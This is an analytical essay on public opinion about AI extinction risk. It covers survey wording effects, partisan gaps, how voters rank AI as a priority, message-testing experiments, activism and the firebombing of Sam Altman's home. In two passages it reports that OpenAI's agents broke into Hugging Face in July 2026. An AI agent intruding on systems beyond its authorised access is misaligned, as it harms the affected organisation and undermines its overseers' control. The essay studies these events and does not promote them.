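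Asking about "a technology" instead of AI made less difference. In a YouGov survey from 18 February to 1 March 2026, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, 4 points below the AI figure a month later and within sampling error. But the wording changed the gap between the parties. Democrats were 9 points more concerned than Republicans about "a technology" (46% and 37%), but only 4 points more about AI (52% and 48%).

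People's concern about a threat does not always match how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov reported that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For an act of God, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned. In April 2026, 45% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI, but in a poll for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June, only about a quarter of voters thought it likely.

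Merely naming a danger seems to create some concern. In the same April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than the 46% concerned about extinction from AI, even though the first category includes the second. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more plausible than a general one. Some of the 46% had probably not been worrying about AI before they were asked about it.

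Still, some changes of wording made little difference. Critics had complained that the first April 2023 poll primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. The second poll dropped that introduction, added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI couldn't cause it. Again, 46% were concerned. YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% among people shown no arguments, 61% among those shown the arguments for a pause and 60% among those shown arguments from both sides.

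### What a before-and-after comparison would need

None of these polls can measure the effect of Coxon's post, because none asked the same question in the same way shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Quinnipiac asked its harm question six months apart. YouGov has a useful starting point from 25–27 July, when 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but it would need a second wave soon after the post. YouGov also asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) in April and again on 5 November, but a comparison of those dates would cover seven months of other news. The Annenberg panel has the best design, but its last interviews were on 19 July.

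Even well-timed polls might miss the effect because it could be small. Suppose a third of American adults saw the post or heard about it, and the share of them who were concerned rose by 5 points. The national figure would rise by 1.7 points. By the approximation used earlier for thumbnails, adjusted for the weighting in YouGov's surveys, each poll would need about 23,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that rise. Polls of 1,100 people can reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. A flat trend is therefore compatible with warnings that persuade many viewers, and with the small shifts that the experiments found among readers.

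A larger problem is that much else happened that week. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown on 12 September, Public First began its interviews on the 13th, and President Trump rejected calls for more oversight on the 14th. If Public First had also asked the same questions a week earlier, any change in the answers would have included the effect of all the news in between.

A survey that happened to be in progress on 8 September could do better. Researchers would compare people who answered on the 7th with those who answered on the 9th, before most of the later events. They would have to check that the two groups had similar ages and politics, because people who answer a survey promptly may differ from those who need reminders. Researchers could also ask members of a panel whether they had seen the post, then compare how much answers changed among those who had and those who had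 not. This would be less convincing, because people who saw the post were probably already following AI news and may have seen other warnings.

### Other reasons for opinion to change

Job fears fit the changes in young people's opinions well. McClain and Park report the share of people who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and the share who are more concerned than excited about AI. The table shows the percentage-point change in each between August 2024 and June 2026.

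| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |

The age groups come in the same order in both columns. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, and a general loss of trust in AI could have changed both answers. But Gallup (2026) found the same pattern. The share of adults under 30 who think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share among all adults rose from 73% to 79%.

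Opposition to data centers grew even faster. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of respondents opposing new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% between February–March and June–July 2026, but the panel members' expectations about AI's overall impact hardly changed. This weakens the argument that anger over data centers made the public receptive to Coxon's warning, though people may still have become angrier at AI companies without becoming more pessimistic about the technology.

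More people are also using AI themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. This experience could reduce concern by making AI seem ordinary, or increase it by exposing AI's faults. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 53% said they had come across an AI "hallucination", or made-up answer.

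Warnings from company leaders reach people through newspapers and television as well as social media. About half of the respondents in Public First's poll thought that leaders who say AI could kill humanity believe it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. Real incidents may be more persuasive than warnings. Speakers at a discussion of The Argument's poll thought a crisis might finally make AI a major public issue, and OpenAI's agents caused at least a small crisis when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in came after the spring YouGov and Quinnipiac polls and before the September polls, so its effect can't be separated from that of Coxon's post.

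### People who hear more about AI

The trend polls break their results down by age, party, education or use of AI, but not by where people learn about AI. A survey that included this question could compare the beliefs of people who watch YouTube with the beliefs of those who don't. The nearest substitutes in the existing polls are questions about how much people have heard about AI, know about it or use it.

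Surveys differ on whether people more familiar with AI are more worried about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 29% expected its impact on the country to be negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount and 54% expected a negative impact. So the people who had heard most were the least pessimistic. But in April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Heavy users may both see more good in AI and take its dangers more seriously because they think it is more capable.

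Self-rated knowledge of AI is similarly linked to strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Learning about AI may make people worry, or worried people may look for information and recommender systems then show them more of it. Self-rated knowledge is also an uncertain measure, since it partly reflects confidence.

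A third factor, such as age, can produce the same correlation. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults also hear more about AI, so a survey from that year would have linked exposure to concern even if neither caused the other.

By April 2026 that age gap had disappeared, with 43% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest concerned. This fits poorly with the idea that online video drives fear of extinction, because concern seems to have fallen most in the group that hears most about AI. The size of the change is uncertain, since each age group had only about 200 to 300 people and the 2023 poll asked about likelihood first. But young adults' general worry about AI clearly rose in Pew's surveys over the same period. That worry seems to have more to do with jobs and daily life than with human extinction.

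### What the partisan gap implies

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, but were 17 points apart in September 2026. Results from other surveys differ on whether there is a political gap. In October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that demographics explained only 8% of the differences between people. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also reports similar levels of concern in both parties, and the Wisconsin survey found almost no gap in July 2026. The percentages below are for Democrats and Republicans unless the table gives another group.

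| Poll | Answer | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 52% | 48% |
| Wisconsin, July 2026 | AI at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Public First, September 2026 (Harris and Trump voters) | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 70% | 60% |
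| YouGov, September 2026 (liberals and conservatives) | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI risks very serious | 53% | 29% |

The two sides differ most in how many people give strong answers. Most people on both sides see some risk, so a question that combines mild and strong worry can miss a difference in intensity. Some Democrats also don't call themselves liberal, so the apparent widening between spring and September may partly come from comparing different groups.

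If online warnings raised concern equally in everyone they reached, conservatives' concern should have risen too, unless very few of them saw the warnings. A large difference in exposure seems unlikely. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Even if hearing about AI had made all of those extra Democrats concerned, the gap would have widened by only 9 points. The gap between liberals and conservatives changed by 20 points, from 3 in one direction to 17 in the other. Exposure to warnings may have differed more between liberals and conservatives than exposure to AI news in general, but the difference would have to be very large to explain that change.

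More likely, people with different politics reacted differently to the same news. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026. Among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%, while the national figure barely changed. This reversal was complete before Coxon posted. The White House changed hands in that period, and Trump has promoted AI development and dismissed fears of extinction. That gave Democrats new reasons to distrust the industry and Republicans new reasons to trust it, regardless of what they watched online.

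Online exposure could still have contributed. A video of Sanders being briefed on superintelligence might worry a liberal viewer but leave a conservative one unmoved or even more sceptical. Those effects would partly cancel out in a national average. An experiment could test this by randomly showing liberals and conservatives the same warning from either Sanders or a Republican such as Ted Cruz. If each side responded mainly to its own politician, the gap between liberals and conservatives would reflect who delivers the warnings more than how many people see them.

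## Whether concern becomes priority or action

American voters who think AI will probably destroy humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, and about 4% put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely.

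| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with 5.5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the percentages are rounded, the first figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, so the groups may differ modestly. Roughly two-thirds of those who made AI a top issue did not think it likely to cause extinction. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or data centers.

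Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until afterward.

AI also competes with other problems for a place in the top two. Alec Tyson of the polling company Ipsos told The Verge, in an article reposted by TechYes (2026), that there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues. In an Ipsos poll, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down. Yet when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds, AI did not come near the top. A voter who can't pay this month's rent has good reason to treat that as more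 urgent than a catastrophe they expect in 40 years.

### Priorities before and after September 2026

Other polls from the spring also found that few people prioritised AI. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts chose it as the issue that Congress should make its top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, but it had gained more importance than any other issue.

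The October figures look much higher. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote.

Most of the gap between 6% and 35% probably comes from differences in the questions. The Argument limited people to two issues. AP-NORC's respondents could name many more, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran, compared with 35% for AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of these five issues. A pollster would have to repeat The Argument's question, with the same limit of two, to find out whether more people made AI a priority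 after September.

In the same AP-NORC survey, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to Sanders and Catalini (2026) in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. About as many wanted Congress to prioritise investigating the Trump administration, and about twice as many wanted it to prioritise lowering the cost of living. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war were the leading issues in Gallup's October survey. In that survey, 47% of registered voters called the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote, compared with 30% for the construction of data centers. By the autumn a sizable minority considered AI important, but it was still well below the leading issues, and the data center question did not measure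 concern about extinction.

### Which messages people say would move them

In two experiments, conducted in different countries with different methods, extinction ranked last among the harms that might get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the American one in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. According to Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. The three organisations had already argued from earlier surveys that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and they ran the experiment to validate that argument. Otherwise, they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last, since all three want the public to demand action on AI risk.

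The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating everything as important. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, which gives around 3,500 showings per message across the survey.

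Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is wrong.

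Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down its average. In the mental health theme, a message in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist did so poorly that the theme would have scored about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues think themes matter more than wording, but three different extinction messages might have scored somewhat better.

MaxDiff also can't show whether any message would make people act. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as best rather than worst, so one theme has to come last, and the ranking could be the same whether all six themes would lead people to contact their representatives or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents chose the most "compelling" message. People can find a message compelling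 without being moved by it, as with AI Impacts' placebo argument.

The British experiment more directly measured willingness to act. It came from the Social Change Lab, which studies how protest movements start, grow and succeed. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of the group had described resistance to AI as scattered and local, aimed at specific harms rather than the larger risks. In the lab's preregistered trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults were randomly assigned to read about various harms of AI. They then reported how willing they were to act, and the lab combined their answers into an index.

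| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The two experiments had similar results for extinction but not for jobs. Messages about jobs came first in the American test but well behind those about the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, which could have outranked those about jobs. Focus groups run by the American researchers suggest another reason for the difference. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore seem compelling without giving people a reason to contact a politician.

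The Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That result is a correlation, since the researchers could not randomly assign people to be angry, and angry people may already have been more politically active. If anger does cause action, a warning about extinction might prompt more action when it blames someone, as Coxon's did. An experiment could test this by giving some people a warning that names the companies responsible and others the same warning without the names.

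### Starting with present harms

Campaigners could address both jobs and extinction by starting with one and leading up to the other. Engagious, an American research firm, tried this with conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show how they reacted to each sentence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client, but the script called for tests of AI systems, a "kill switch" and other rules, so the client probably favored regulation.

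The recommended script starts with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then describes the Hugging Face incident, moves on to possible catastrophes and ends with six specific policies.

In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After the Hugging Face incident replaced that section, Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible. Many were horrified by the incident, and most had never heard of it. It is therefore less likely to have prepared a mass audience for Coxon's warning a few weeks later, though the people who shared his thread early may have known about it.

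The comparison between rounds is weak evidence, because Engagious changed more than one part of the script. The August version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also small, and their participants influence one another. A randomised experiment with two versions of the script, identical except for the Hugging Face story, would show how much the story matters.

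Engagious also found in July that participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to persuade people about extinction. But a campaigner who wants to halt superintelligence can't rely on that support, because none of the six policies would stop its development. A voter persuaded by an argument about electricity bills may consider the matter settled once the bills come down.

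### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. They drew these reasons from research on other subjects and did not test them in their own survey.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to what they already believe. If this is right, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but soon make them reject the message.

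The experiments on belief mostly count against this, since people who read warnings usually raised their estimates slightly. Participants may still have pushed the subject out of their minds the next day, which none of those experiments measured. One of the paper's own examples also doesn't fit the theory well. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, confronted viewers with mass death, yet the researchers count it among the films that successfully mobilised the public. They explain that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, familiarity with a danger can overcome the urge to avoid thinking about death, and the bigger problem for AI warnings is that nothing like an AI takeover has happened before.

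People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, a tendency called the self-reference effect, and this can keep concern about advanced AI from becoming a priority. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than people losing control of a superintelligence, which has never happened. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons, 37% pandemics and only 9% AI. These answers fit this explanation, because the three more common answers have all already harmed people on a large scale.

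The remaining barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every six months. In five years, they could complete 1,024-hour tasks. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects another hour every six months would predict 11 hours. That person might accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think it is generations away. The bias would mainly affect expected timing, and it can't explain why AI isn't a priority for the 27% of voters who already consider extinction likely.

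Those voters may see nothing they can do. Most stories that move people to act have someone to rescue, but extinction leaves no survivors and gives an ordinary viewer nothing obvious to do. People in research by Trippenbach and colleagues felt similarly about AI in general, describing it as something that happens to them. This barrier should be easier to lower than the others, because a video can end with a specific request. The Siliconversations video that did so produced at least one email for every 40 views.

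### Why a popular subject can mobilise few people

A film about a subject that most people would rank last as a priority can still get millions of views. In a country with 250 million adults, a subject that interests only 2% of them has a potential audience of 5 million. Recommender systems are built to find those people, whereas a survey gives everyone's answers equal weight.

Averages can also obscure a small group of people who would do a lot. Suppose a message about jobs gives every adult a 1% chance of writing to a representative, while a message about extinction gives 2% of adults a 60% chance and has no effect on the rest. The extinction message would produce 20% more letters (from 1.2% of adults rather than 1%), but it would score far lower in a MaxDiff survey because 98% of people would prefer the jobs message. This objection applies less to the Social Change Lab's trial, which measured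 how willing people were to act, and extinction still came last there. Even so, people who say they are willing to act may not do so, and for a campaign that needs only a few thousand committed people, the number of people at the top of the scale matters more than the average.

Watching is also easier than acting. Someone may watch a film about the end of the world because the host is good or the story is exciting, just as people watch disaster films. Campaigners want viewers to act, but YouTube's ranking doesn't measure whether they do.

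View counts and message tests also conflict less than they seem to. Some videos about the dangers of advanced AI did draw large audiences, but other complaints about AI were more common in the Free Systems sample of videos.

### What people have done

More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That rate is much higher than one email per 40 views, but the participants were already answering questions about AI and had the petition in front of them. The figure also includes participants who read about the environment, jobs and relationships, so it doesn't show how many people would sign after reading about extinction alone.

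Few people have protested over the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, held its biggest protest yet in London in February 2026, drawing about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. The comparison exaggerates the difference in motivation, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and a town council can reject a building while no single official can stop superintelligence. But it does show that people are much easier to organise around a local decision.

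Warnings of extinction have worked better with politicians. ControlAI has used them to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. This approach doesn't depend on many voters being worried. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide it. They see this as a reason to mobilise the public, because technology companies have more influence with those groups. But it also means that a small campaign group can achieve something by talking directly to the people who decide.

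Internet searches give a rough idea of whether warnings lead people to look for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. This fits their view that concrete harms move people more. But a person who has watched a 35-minute film about extinction may not need to search for the term, and many people who search after a news story are only following the news.

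King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely for privacy and security reasons. Some of them were positive about AI overall. Limiting use is a form of action, but it has little to do with concern about extinction, and people often misreport their own habits.

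There is even less evidence about careers. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. Even a few such decisions could matter more to a donor than thousands of emails, since each may lead to decades of work. But these people were recalling a choice they made years earlier, and they might have found the field without the videos. Career advice organisations could ask every applicant what first interested them in AI risk, then check a year later who had changed jobs.

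### The November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, 71% of Americans preferred candidates who support stricter rules for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). People can easily state this preference without being willing to abandon their party over it. Voters who want stricter rules can still choose a candidate who opposes such rules if they care more about taxes or abortion.

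It was also unclear which party would gain from concern about AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on AI. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac analyst listed AI among the issues on which independent voters were siding with Democrats.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* said that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well and those funded by the AI industry had done poorly. These results are hard to credit to the groups' messages, because most Democrats did well that year and a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway.

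Elections could still be a good way to measure priority. Researchers could show voters pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on AI, prices and abortion vary at random, then see how often a candidate's position on AI changes which one voters choose. This would show what voters are willing to give up for stricter AI rules, which the question about preferring such rules does not. Repeating the experiment with people who had just watched a film about extinction would show whether the film changed their votes or only their opinions.

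### Distress and fatalism

A warning can also upset people without leading them to act. If anger is the only emotion that predicts action, a film that frightens viewers without angering them may not lead them to write letters. Warnings could also make viewers fatalistic, and surveys may not detect this because people who have given up hope may still report more concern and a higher estimate of the risk.

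There is little direct evidence on how common either reaction is. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57% of students said they felt daunted by the future, but 60% also worried about finding work in a world with AI, so extinction may not be what daunted them. The experiments on belief could easily have measured both effects by asking participants whether anything could still prevent a catastrophe, and by contacting them a few weeks later to ask about anxiety and sleep. Without a comparison group, the answers would mostly reflect anxiety that participants already had.

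### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious charge against AI risk content is that it encourages violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

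Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had called the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout, and thought she might have helped him. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported new details about his mental health from a court appearance in July.

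If the suspect wrote the posts, he knew the extinction argument, which makes Lehane's claim plausible. But that doesn't show that the book or any video contributed to the attack, since someone who already hated AI companies might seek out a book that criticises them. The book calls for governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which requires laws and treaties. A great many people have read or watched the extinction argument without hurting anyone.

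Even if nearly everyone who sees a warning about AI remains peaceful, that doesn't rule out the possibility that it makes a few people violent. If a warning reached 10 million people and made one in 10 million violent, we would expect about one attack. But an effect that rare can't be ruled out for almost any angry political message that reaches a large audience.

Lehane's account also leaves out the industry's own part in spreading the idea. The July script that Engagious tested could cite Altman, Musk and Amodei as people who had warned about catastrophic risks. Company leaders have issued some of the best-known warnings of extinction, so if such warnings are dangerous in themselves, theirs are too. A narrower charge would be that hostile language about particular people is dangerous, whatever it says about AI. That would apply to a post calling executives murderers but not to a calm explanation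 of why a system might escape control.

Other threats that spring suggest fear of extinction is not the only motive. Ellis and colleagues describe violent rhetoric growing along with general opposition to AI, including anger over jobs and data centers. A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children over something he believed had been stolen. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, another man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. That incident ended without violence or an arrest.

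The trial may produce better evidence. The manifesto and the suspect's messages could show whether he expected AI to kill everyone, when he came to believe it and what he had been reading or watching at the time. If he made his plans before he became interested in the book, Lehane's explanation would be much less likely. If he made them soon afterwards, the book or similar warnings may have influenced him, but his mental health and any help he had would still be possible causes.
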